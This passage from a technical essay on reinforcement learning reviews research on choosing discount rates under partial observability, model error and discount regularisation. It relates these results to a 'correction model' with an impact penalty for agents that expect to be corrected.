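*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) splits the resulting loss into bias, which comes from looking less far ahead even with a perfect model, and variance, which comes from errors in the agent's model. Lowering the discount rate tends to increase the bias and reduce the variance, so the best rate depends on the quality of the model.

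They argue that the bias tends to be smaller when the agent sees less. They prove that partial observability never increases how much an agent's choice of action can change the probabilities of what it will face next. An agent with less control over its future has less to gain from planning far ahead.

To test this, they generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The agent acted only on its latest observation. A finite MDP has a discount rate, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which further increases don't improve the policy. This factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell. With a single observation for all ten states, an agent with γ = 0 did as well as any other.

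One experiment trained agents on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with different levels of sensor noise and five discount rates from 0 to 0.98. Without noise, the highest rate was best. With moderate noise, a lower rate could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These results are about agents with limited memory or data, and give no reason to lower the discount rate of an agent with an exact model and exact beliefs.

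The best discount rate can also differ between situations in the same environment. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, gave the CartPole agent a high-reward zone to one side of its starting position. In some runs the zone stayed where it was, and in others it switched sides at most steps. The agents planned with a model in which the zone never moved. Planning further ahead helped when the zone stayed in place, but could lead to very poor results when it moved.

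Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that planning with discount factor (1 − ε)γ gives the same optimal policy as planning with γ in a changed world. In that world, the agent jumps with probability ε to a random state, drawn from a distribution that is the same for every state and action. The jump adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it can't affect which action is best. The algebra closely resembles that of the correction model.

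With ε = p, this is the prefix discount rate. The correction model differs in that, with probability p, the agent receives the average optimal value V*_D(s, γ), which depends on the state it has reached. If that value were the same in every state, the penalty would disappear and only the lower discount rate would remain. The impact penalty is thus the part of the correction model that a lower discount rate can't reproduce.

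More data weakens only one of the two reasons for a lower rate. An agent with a perfect model still needs the rate (1 − p)γ if a correction is coming, but it has less need to lower γ to reduce estimation error as its model improves. A single lower rate is also a crude remedy for estimation error. Rathnam and colleagues show that it acts like a prior that adds ε/(1 − ε) imaginary observations for every real one. At ε = 0.1, an action tried 900 times gets 100 imaginary observations, and one tried nine times gets only one. They consider this backwards because the agent should rely most on the data where it has the most, and they propose setting ε separately for each state and action.

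If a designer also lowers the rate used to compute the average optimal values because the model is unreliable, lost options look less valuable, as in the earlier example of the van that left the fork too soon.
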